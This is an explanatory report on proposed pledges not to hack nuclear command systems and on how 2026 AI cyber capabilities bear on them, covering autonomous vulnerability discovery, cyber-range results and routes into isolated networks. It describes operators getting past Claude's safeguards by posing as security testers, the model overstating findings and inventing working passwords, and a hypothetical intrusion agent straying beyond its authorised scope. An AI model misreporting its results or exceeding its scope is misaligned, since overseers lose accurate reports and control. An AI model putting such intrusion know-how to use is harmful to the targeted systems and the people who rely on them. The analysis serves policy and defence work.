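# How AI vulnerability discovery and autonomous intrusion affect pledges not to hack nuclear command systems

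## What would states promise, and what would break the promise?

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people through which a country's leaders get warning of an attack and send orders to their nuclear forces. Much of it runs on software, and a rival who breaks into that software may be able to read, delay or falsify what passes through it. Experts from the United States, Russia and China have therefore proposed that their governments make restraint pledges, which are political promises not to conduct some or all cyber operations against each other's NC3.

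The two best-developed proposals, from 2021 and 2023, predate AI systems that can find software flaws and break into networks with little human direction. How such systems affect a pledge depends a good deal on its wording, above all on whether it bans spying as well as sabotage.

Governments keep the details of NC3 secret. Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021), a Chinese-American team, used only public sources for *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* and said they did not know the details of either country's ability to attack the other's nuclear networks. Almost all analysis from outside government has the same limit.

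### From warning sensor to launch crew

The parts of NC3 are easiest to see by tracing a launch order from the first warning to the weapon. A satellite picks up what may be a missile launch, and a radar on the ground later picks up the missile itself. Software turns the raw signals into a track that identifies an object, its speed and its likely point of impact. Communications links carry the track to a warning centre, where officers judge whether it is real, and then to the head of state, who sees it on displays assembled by other software. If the leader decides to launch, staff turn the decision into a coded message. Radio stations, satellites, aircraft and cables relay the message to submarines, bomber bases or missile crews. A crew checks the code to confirm that the order is genuine before preparing the weapon, which has its own guidance computer.

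In some scenarios the leader has days to deliberate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US general Jack Shanahan (2025) points out that in others the leader may have only minutes, such as when deciding whether to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land.

This is a simplified and rather American picture. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) found that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the US definition includes the infrastructure for watching, planning, deciding and directing forces. The systems share the purpose of giving leaders timely warning and letting them carry out nuclear plans. But two governments could sign a promise about "NC3" and mean different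 things by the term.

NC3 is made up of many networks. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and many non-nuclear sensors and networks feed into them. Levite and colleagues also count supporting systems, such as power supplies, as part of NC3. They describe a mixture of old and modern components that engineers have modified piecemeal over many years, so even the few people cleared to see the whole system struggle to understand it.

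Nearly every step of the order's path relies on software, which creates possible points of entry. *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), the product of a US-Russian expert dialogue convened by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), names several: radars and satellites whose signals an intruder could fake, the channels that carry a launch authorization, components inside bombers, submarines and missiles, and the supply chain behind all of them. The report predicts that both countries will build off-the-shelf technology into their modernized systems. An outsider can study a commercial product without access to a nuclear network, though it is not public which products are used in which parts of NC3.

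A pledge would also be harder to keep where nuclear and non-nuclear missions use the same networks, satellites or facilities, an overlap known as entanglement. Levite and colleagues write that China may already run its conventional and nuclear missiles through one command system, and US defence officials have described a planned command network for all the services as "intertwined" with NC3. An intruder trying to blind a rival's conventional forces could enter its nuclear systems without knowing it.

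### Four acts that a defender may confuse

People use "hacking" for several different things, and a pledge has to separate them.

1. Finding a flaw. Someone examines a product that the rival also uses and discovers a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that lets a person make the product do what its owner did not intend. If the maker does not yet know about the flaw, and so has not fixed it, it is a zero-day. All this can happen on the finder's own copy of the product, and the rival sees nothing.

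2. Gaining access. An operator uses an exploit, which is working code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw, to enter the rival's network. A hidden ability to enter at will is secret access, whether or not anyone has done harm with it.

3. Leaving an implant. The operator installs software that stays behind to keep the way in open, to collect information or to await a later command.

4. Disrupting a function. Messages stop, a radar shows something false, a crew cannot confirm an order.

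The first act touches nothing that belongs to the rival and the last does damage, but the acts between them are hard to tell apart. An attacker must first explore a network from the inside, largely with the same tools a spy uses. Levite and colleagues quote a veteran cyber operator: "when you are in, you are in." A technician who discovers an intruder therefore knows that someone gained access but not why. Experts in the NTI dialogue worried that one side might be collecting data while the other believed it had found a "time bomb". Even a disruption may look at first like an ordinary malfunction. The technician also faces the problem of attribution, or establishing who carried out the operation and on whose behalf, since a third country can disguise itself as either rival.

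### One implant, two verdicts

In a hypothetical case, State A's intelligence service finds a zero-day in the management software of a commercial network device. State B uses the device at a relay that passes messages from its headquarters to its missile units. In March, A's operators enter the relay and leave an implant. The implant sends nothing and changes nothing, and B's technicians find it in October.

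If the two states had promised not to *attack* each other's NC3, A would have kept its word, because the implant did not delay or alter any messages. A could even argue that the implant made war less likely, since it would have let A confirm in a crisis that B was not preparing to launch. B cannot test that argument, because the same implant might also have accepted a command to shut down the relay. Under this wording, A would break the promise only when the relay failed, which could be when B needed it.

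Suppose instead they had promised not to *access* each other's NC3. A would have broken the promise in March, on the day its operators entered the system, and B could say so in October without guessing at A's motives. This is the main attraction of the stricter wording, but it requires A to give up whatever it hoped to learn from access.

Neither wording prohibits finding or keeping a zero-day. If A's service found the flaw, wrote an exploit and stored both unused, it would have kept either promise but be one step from breaking it. A ban on searching for such flaws would be hard even to define, because the same flaw exists in every copy of the device, including the copies that A uses and needs to protect.

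The states may also disagree about the relay. If it also carries conventional traffic, A may say, perhaps truthfully, that it did not know the relay had anything to do with nuclear weapons.

### What two groups of experts have proposed

NTI chose the strict wording. Its text calls on the United States and Russia to refrain from attacks, exploitations and network intrusions within NC3 and warning systems, expressly including intrusions for intelligence and surveillance. The text came out of a dialogue between nongovernmental US and Russian specialists, who met first in Moscow in 2019 and then online until the end of 2021. A former head of staff of Russia's Strategic Rocket Force and a former US assistant secretary of defense took part, though taking part did not commit anyone to every recommendation.

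The forbidden targets include delivery vehicles, warheads, known suppliers and the industrial base, as well as the nuclear enterprise of any country that complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Either government could start alone by making a "non-targeting pledge". The general recommendation covers peacetime and periods of increased tension, but the specific step on digital intelligence gathering mentions only peacetime, so a state could argue that this step does not apply when tensions rise. Neither passage covers war.

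Under a separate recommendation, any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's deterrent would need approval from the officials who can order nuclear use. A complete ban would make this rule largely unnecessary, so the drafters presumably expected some operations to remain possible, at least in wartime. They also wanted both states to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, with a possible exception for attacks that severely damage NC3 or warning systems.

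The China-US paper grew out of four years of work by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Levite and colleagues explored a formal commitment not to conduct any cyber intrusion into "core" NC3. The commitment would again cover espionage, so governments would still seek information about each other's nuclear forces, but by other means. They would also take extra care that operations elsewhere did not accidentally spread into the core. Since neither government is eager to say what its core includes, the paper offers several ways to define it, and the invented relay shows how much the choice matters.

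In the most ambitious version, the states agree on a generic description of what is off-limits, which might cover command posts, early-warning systems, weapons, the links between them and essential support such as power. B's relay is one of those links, so A broke the promise in March. In a second version, each state gives the other a list of its own off-limits elements. Whether A broke the promise then depends on whether B listed the relay, and B had a reason not to, because the list would show A where to look. A state that lists nothing has to accept that the other may enter its systems by accident without breaking the promise. In a third version, neither state discloses anything in advance, but both exercise extreme caution. A state that detects an intruder in what it considers its core notifies the suspect, who must withdraw at once or give a reassuring explanation. If A did not know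 what the relay was for, the first clear test of its compliance would come in October, when B complains. Any of these versions could be limited to peacetime.

NTI recommends its pledge, while the Carnegie paper records a disagreement about one. The Chinese participants generally welcomed such restraint and thought it would ease the pressure on China to enlarge its arsenal and raise its alert levels. The American experts mostly found it inadvisable or impractical. They assumed that China would be the one to start a conflict, did not want to give up a means of limiting Chinese escalation, and doubted that China would comply. They instead suggested the more modest step of classified studies and exercises on how operations against Chinese NC3 could go wrong.

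The underlying disagreement is about how valuable the spying is. NTI holds that giving it up would pose no real threat to either side's strategic calculations, and says in a footnote that such information would probably not be decisive. Levite and colleagues call intelligence from inside NC3 highly valuable because it can show whether an adversary is preparing a nuclear strike, and they consider evidence that it is not equally useful. Nobody can settle the point from public evidence, but the American experts' reluctance fits better with Levite and colleagues' view. If they are right, governments would give up much more under a no-access pledge than NTI's footnote suggests.

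### What governments have promised so far

There is no public record of any nuclear-armed state adopting a pledge of either kind by late November 2026, though leaders could have exchanged assurances privately.

The commitment that people most often bring up is the November 2024 agreement between US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping that AI must never supplant human judgment in authorizing or executing a nuclear launch. Shanahan describes it as nonbinding. It covers who decides to use nuclear weapons but does not restrict hacking. State A could fully comply while its implant sat in B's relay. A human would still make B's decision, perhaps based on a warning that an intruder had falsified. A year later, Su and colleagues surveyed multilateral discussions of AI and nuclear forces and found that these also centred on human control over nuclear use.

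The diplomacy of autumn 2026 did not change this. Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and pledged to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points, no timetable and no mention of cyber operations, NC3 or AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

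The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is also a promise about decisions, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement from the talks.

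The closest existing commitment on hacking may come from a United Nations expert process, cited by NTI, in which the United States and Russia accepted that states should not attack critical civilian infrastructure. It does not single out nuclear command, and NTI added that events in Ukraine had called it into question. Newer expert proposals address AI and nuclear command systems together, but they had no official endorsement, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

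A pledge would also have few treaties to support it. New START, which capped US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and China has barely any agreements with the United States on reducing nuclear risk, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

### Where AI comes in

AI could affect a pledge in three ways, each at a different point in the relay example. One is by changing A's motives. A's service had to find a flaw before it could get into the relay. If AI makes that search quick and easy, it becomes practical for A to look for a way in long before it has any use for one, and a promise to stay out means giving up access that A could easily get.

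A could also break its promise by accident. It might sign a no-access pledge, intending to keep it, and then send an intrusion agent (an AI system that plans and carries out a break-in with little or no human direction) into some other military network. The agent's operators would have set its scope, meaning the targets it may access and the actions it may take. But the agent might stray outside that scope and enter the relay through a connection that nobody in A knew about.

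Finally, AI could improve monitoring. B needed seven months to find the implant. With AI-assisted defence, it might need only days, or it might find and fix the flaw before anyone exploits it. A government that expects its implants to be found has more reason to keep its promise, provided the other side can also tell who planted them.

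## What can AI systems now find and break into?

AI systems became much better at finding flaws and writing exploits during 2026, and in some tests they can now carry an intrusion through a whole network. The tests used commercial software and simulated company networks. No public test has targeted a nuclear command network.

### How a model searches for flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, use a model to look for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. It repeats this until it can demonstrate a flaw or reports that it found none.

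Most attempts find nothing important, so the researchers run many in parallel. The model first ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain a flaw, and each copy of the model then starts on a different file. A final copy reviews the reports and throws out the trivial ones.

Running the program helps confirm that a flaw is real, because language models sometimes describe flaws that do not exist. Many serious flaws make a program read or write memory it should not touch, and an existing tool detects this automatically. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser reports of 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, and all 112 were real. Reports that a login page lets someone in without a password are harder to verify, because no similar tool detects that kind of flaw automatically.

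Companies often sell software only in compiled form, as machine instructions without the source code. When they do, the model reconstructs a plausible version of the source, then searches it for flaws while checking against the original compiled code. Carlini and colleagues say they found flaws this way in closed-source browsers, operating systems and smartphone firmware, working entirely offline. A state could do the same with its own copy of a network device that a rival uses.

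### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its researchers had spent several weeks using the model to look for flaws, mainly in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. They reported thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws and said the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

In the clearest comparison with an older model, researchers had Opus 4.6 try to turn Firefox flaws into working exploits against the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws itself, and Mozilla had since fixed them. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 more cases.

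A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where outside data enters the code. The researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the top step, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

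The searches were cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total for all thousand runs better reflects the cost of finding it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000. These sums presumably leave out the salaries of the people who checked the results, but they are trivial for an intelligence service.

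Expertise may also matter less than it did. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to run their own code on a remote machine and had a complete exploit by the next morning.

Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did better from inside the machine, where nearly a dozen times it combined two to four flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences which merely make an attack tedious will lose much of their value, while those that create a hard barrier will remain important. This distinction is relevant to any old network protected partly by how laborious it is to understand.

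### Who has checked the figures?

By April, people had reviewed only a small part of the model's reports. Anthropic's contractors went through 198, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. That is a good result, but the contractors worked for Anthropic and saw reports that had already passed its filters. The claim of thousands of serious flaws depends on the rest being of similar quality.

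Outsiders have confirmed some individual flaws. The maintainers of OpenBSD fixed the 27-year-old bug, and FFmpeg's developers fixed three others. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, is listed in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An independent company showed that Opus 4.6 could exploit it with human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview had needed none. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the security firm XBOW also tested Mythos Preview and confirmed that it is strong at analysing source code.

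The overall count, the Firefox scores and the costs are Anthropic's own figures. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when the company published, so it withheld the details and instead published digital fingerprints of some of its unreleased reports. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the company had that report in April.

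Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology, security and financial companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Anthropic presents the programme as a way to give defenders a lasting advantage. In April, though, far more flaws had been found than fixed, and a flaw stays usable until it is fixed.

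### From one flaw to a whole network

An exploit may get an intruder onto one machine while the valuable one is still several networks away. The intruder then has to explore the network, collect passwords, move to other machines and gain more control at each stage. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can do this without help by placing them in simulated networks known as cyber ranges.

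One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines across four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

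A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck there on ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment. GPT-5.5, from the US company OpenAI, matched the April score of 3 in 10 on the company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which gives the new results, also tracks the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the two new models then exceeded that trend. The estimate relies on few long tasks, with only six lasting eight hours or more.

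These ranges are easier to attack than a defended network. The designers planted a route through them, and the model starts with access to the network. Nobody is watching for intruders, there are few defensive tools, and there is no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access. AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

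### Is a hardened network still safe?

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

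OpenAI supported the designation with benchmarks and expert tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, though OpenAI says this was still far better than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test. In the expert tests, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

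Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but reported no successful attack on a fully hardened one. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", but the published results don't make clear whether they did.

Irregular's scores for separate skills are perhaps more relevant to secret access. Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but barely improved on evading detection, scoring 52% compared with Sol's 51%.

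The strongest evidence so far about hardened networks came on 1 December. AISI and the US security company SpecterOps had spent five months building a test network called "Zero Energy", and planted no route through it for attackers. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate office, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection on its computers. To pass, a model had to take control of the research section. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra passed, although AISI had predicted that no model from 2026 would.

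Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Both models worked out attack techniques for themselves by forming hypotheses and running experiments, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

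The result has a significant flaw, because a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login credentials. They therefore did not have to break in from outside, which AISI had meant to be part of the challenge. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and tidy, with no real users or old equipment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the institute tested both models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the exercise.

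AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve them. A state intelligence service would realistically have its skilled hackers steer the model, and AISI did not measure how models perform with that help.

However, no human defenders took part. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that it could evade a capable security team. An intruder would have to evade such a team to keep an implant in place for months.

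### What attackers have done with it

The best-known report of state-linked use predates all of these tests. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributes with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. The operators got around the model's safeguards by pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences.

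Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to exploitation. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Several outside security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would have let others look for the same intruder. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because a thousand automated scans and one decision about whom to attack are not comparable amounts of work. The campaign is reasonable evidence that a state-linked group tried to automate espionage and had some success, but Anthropic's account is the only evidence for the exact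 division of labour and the attribution to China.

More recent attacks have been less sophisticated than the laboratory results might suggest. The NCSC has recorded a rise since September 2026 in intrusions using autonomous tools that security teams normally use to test their own networks. Some of these tools, such as Artex and Cairn, are free to download. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried weak passwords. They did this much faster than before but used no new vulnerabilities.

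Some attackers may still be using AI to find zero-days without appearing in these figures. Victims tend to notice and report noisy attacks on poorly protected organisations, while an intelligence service with a good zero-day would take care to avoid detection. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or another hostile state, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

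### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

Anthropic could detect GTG-1002 because the group was using Anthropic's own service. A group that uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can run it on its own computers with no company watching and can remove its safeguards. The NCSC says that attackers in the autumn cases combined their tools with cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers (Folha de Pernambuco, *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*).

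In mid-2026, leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the four-month figure on short, separate tasks, where China's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was closer to a model from November 2025, seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few simulated networks to test on.

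Open models can also be much cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a long attempt on a range cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far through the network, however.

All of these comparisons are with models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI cautions that they do not predict when open models will match the jump Mythos Preview made. The first indication came in July, when AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Mythos Preview had first completed it a little over three months earlier.

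Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits. In 41 tasks, it never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while leading US models did so in 20, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the frontier. Kimi K3's safeguards did not interfere with either kind of test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

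So the lag was probably shorter for moving through a weakly defended network than for developing a new way into a well-protected product. Both assessments predate the Astra models, which again advanced what the best models can do. A government also might not have to wait for open models to catch up, because it may be able to get a leading closed model from a domestic company with the safeguards off, as AISI did for its tests.

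## How much of this carries over to nuclear command networks?

In the 2026 tests, the AI model had either a copy of the software it was attacking or a connection into the target network. Someone attacking NC3 may have neither. The results therefore carry over best to nuclear systems built from ordinary commercial products, and least to isolated networks full of custom equipment. Most public information about which nuclear systems fit each description is American and predates these models, so any claim about what AI could do to NC3 is partly guesswork.

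### The many buttons behind one order

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who wrote a book on cyber threats to nuclear weapons, told the Hoover Institution that the United States has no single button a president can press to launch a nuclear attack. People have to act at several points before a missile leaves its silo, and they depend on computers at almost every step, from the warning displays to the machinery that opens a bomber's bomb bay doors. An intruder might interfere with any of those computers.

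Lin describes two competing requirements for US forces. They must never use a nuclear weapon without a proper order, and they must always be able to use one when they receive such an order. His slides for the National Academies (2021) give severed communications as an example of an attack on the "always" requirement. Human checks mainly protect the "never" requirement. A forged launch order would still have to pass the crew's authentication, and Lin thinks the United States has done an admirable job of telling proper orders from improper ones. These checks do little against an intruder who only wants to block genuine messages.

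Lin's *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) describes an accidental communications failure in 2010, when launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for an hour because someone had installed a circuit card improperly. An intruder who could cause that fault at will would have a serious capability, though it would fall far short of cutting off contact with the whole US arsenal.

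### Networks cut off from the internet

According to Lin's essay, many senior US military leaders considered the cyber threat to the existing NC3 system "fairly minimal". He attributes this to the system's isolation. Its point-to-point wiring connects particular pieces of equipment, and the system is largely disconnected from other military and civilian networks. Even newly modernized components plug into the old wiring.

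Skill at finding flaws doesn't give an attacker a connection to the target. If State A discovers a zero-day in the device at State B's relay but cannot send the device any data, the zero-day is useless for now. AISI's simulated networks provide little evidence about this problem, because the models started with network access.

Isolation would also separate an intrusion agent from its model. The agent in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign relied on a large model running on Anthropic's computers, which it could not have reached from behind an air gap, a complete physical separation between networks. A could try to send a smaller model across with the implant, but an old relay probably has no computer powerful enough to run one. Or A could write conventional malware in advance, but it would lose much of the ability to improvise that made agents effective in the tests. An implant meant for spying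 would also need a way to send its findings out.

Lin writes that security specialists have repeatedly found connections between supposedly separate networks, and that human carelessness often lets an attacker across even a real air gap. Disconnecting a weapon also doesn't protect it from someone who can physically reach it. AI could help A search thousands of stolen emails and diagrams for a forgotten connection. It could also help A break into the laptop of a technician who will later carry an update to the relay, but A would still have to wait for the technician to make the trip.

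This protection will weaken as the United States replaces its old wiring. In 2014 Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of US Strategic Command, testified that the military was moving from hardwired links to a command network based on the internet protocol. Its components can exchange data far more freely, even if the network is not connected to the public internet, and they use technology that attackers already understand. In 2019 General John Hyten, who then held the same post, called the existing system reliable but said its functionality would be questionable in about a decade.

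### Old machines and missing code

Some of the technology that controls US nuclear weapons dates from the 1950s, according to Federal News Network's *The nation's last line of defense is controlled by really, really old technology*. Lin attributes the low threat of hacking to the way engineers connected the components rather than to their age.

Obscurity is also the protection that AI weakens most. A person might need months to learn a forgotten programming language or an unusual processor's instructions, while Anthropic's researchers have used a model to reconstruct readable code from commercial programs. AI does less to reduce the need to run a program to confirm a suspected flaw, and an attacker may have nothing to run it on if only a few of the target machines were ever made. Old systems may also contain fewer serious flaws. Lin points out that operators have spent decades fixing the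 problems that arose in the existing NC3 system, and no replacement can have such a record when it enters service.

A needs a copy of the code before a model can search it for flaws. A can buy the same commercial device that B uses, but it would have to steal B's custom message-handling software, perhaps from the company that wrote it. AI may make that theft easier. Without the code, a model can at best guess at flaws from documents and from how similar systems work.

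Secrecy can also hinder the defender. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Pentagon reviewers sometimes could not thoroughly examine weapons software because it was proprietary and the department had no right to see it. If A stole such a program, it could use an AI model to search for vulnerabilities in code that B's own security experts had never read.

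A would then want to rehearse the attack. This is very hard, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained in a November 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. An attacker cannot test malware on the real nuclear network, because the test might look like the beginning of a first strike. It has to build a virtual or physical replica, which will only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly classified system.

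AI could assemble a replica from stolen documents faster than engineers could, and then run thousands of attacks against it. But it could not reproduce changes that technicians never wrote down, and NC3 systems have been modified piecemeal for many years. Even the small Zero Energy test network contained a configuration error, though its builders had designed it themselves. An attacker's copy of a nuclear network would presumably contain many more mistakes, any of which could make an attack that works on the replica fail on the real network.

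### Where AI has more to work with

The planned replacements for NC3 equipment are easier targets. Lin's essay lists new early-warning radars, infrared warning satellites, communications satellites, and successors to the aircraft that serve as airborne command posts and message relays. Werner Dahm, then chair of the US Air Force's scientific advisory board, said new delivery systems would also have "some level of connectivity to the rest of the warfighting system".

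If these systems contain commercial operating systems or network devices, the 2026 results on finding flaws apply to those parts almost directly. The attacker still has to deliver the exploit, but doesn't need to steal secret code and avoids much of the difficulty of rehearsing the attack.

Lin's larger worry is complexity. Commanders want a system that does more, which requires more code and more connections between components, and so gives attackers more places to look for flaws. He also thinks systems are most vulnerable when new, because users have not yet found the problems. AI could reduce that early vulnerability if the builders used it to search their own software for flaws before deployment. They would have the source code and the real hardware for testing.

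AI could probably help an attacker most by breaking into suppliers. US aircraft, submarines and missiles contain electronics and software from many companies, each a potential way in. A small contractor's office network is much more like the simulated company networks that models have already broken into than like a nuclear command post. If A's agents can break into fifty suppliers with roughly the effort that one used to take, A has a better chance of finding one that ships software to the relay. A could then alter that software, and B's own staff would carry it across the air gap and install it.

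The drawback is that A lacks control. It may not know which units will receive the component or whether B will install it this year or in five years, and other customers may discover the tampering first. If the relay really is isolated, the altered software also has to work without further instructions.

Maintenance equipment can also give intruders a way in, because even an isolated system needs repairs, diagnostic checks and new software. The F-35 fighter, which is to take over NATO's nuclear bombing role from older aircraft, will need at least 8 million lines of code, according to Lin, and has a separate computer-based logistics system to support repairs. Equipment that moves between a supplier, a workshop and a weapon can carry malware between them. In his slides *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), Lin reports that security measures in some Pentagon tests stopped remote users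 but not insiders or people nearby. The F-35 is a delivery vehicle, so tampering with it would break the pledge NTI proposed but might not break one limited to command networks.

Shared satellites and communications give an attacker another way to approach NC3. Lin's slides list two American examples of entanglement, the early-warning satellites and the Advanced Extremely High Frequency communications satellites. The warning satellites can detect both intercontinental missiles and the shorter-range missiles used in conventional war, and building a second set for the shorter-range missiles would be expensive. Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the planned command network for all the US services, would extend this sharing. Hyten said in 2020 that NC3 would operate in elements of the network.

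Every conventional unit on a shared system needs equipment and accounts, and an intrusion agent could look for the weakest of them. Access to a shared network would not by itself let A read or forge nuclear messages, which have their own codes and procedures. Delaying or blocking the messages might be easier, because A would only need to control the equipment that carries them.

### What auditors found in US weapons

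A 2018 GAO audit, which Lin cites repeatedly, is the best public evidence on how well the Pentagon secures new systems. It found that the department's testers routinely discovered mission-critical vulnerabilities in weapons under development, using fairly simple tools and mostly going undetected.

According to Lin's slides, the Pentagon's testers got into one system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. In a second test they watched operators' screens in real time, and in a third they displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. One team downloaded 100 gigabytes of data. Some testers got in with default passwords for open-source software. In some cases the operators detected the testers and did nothing. Programme officials still insisted their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

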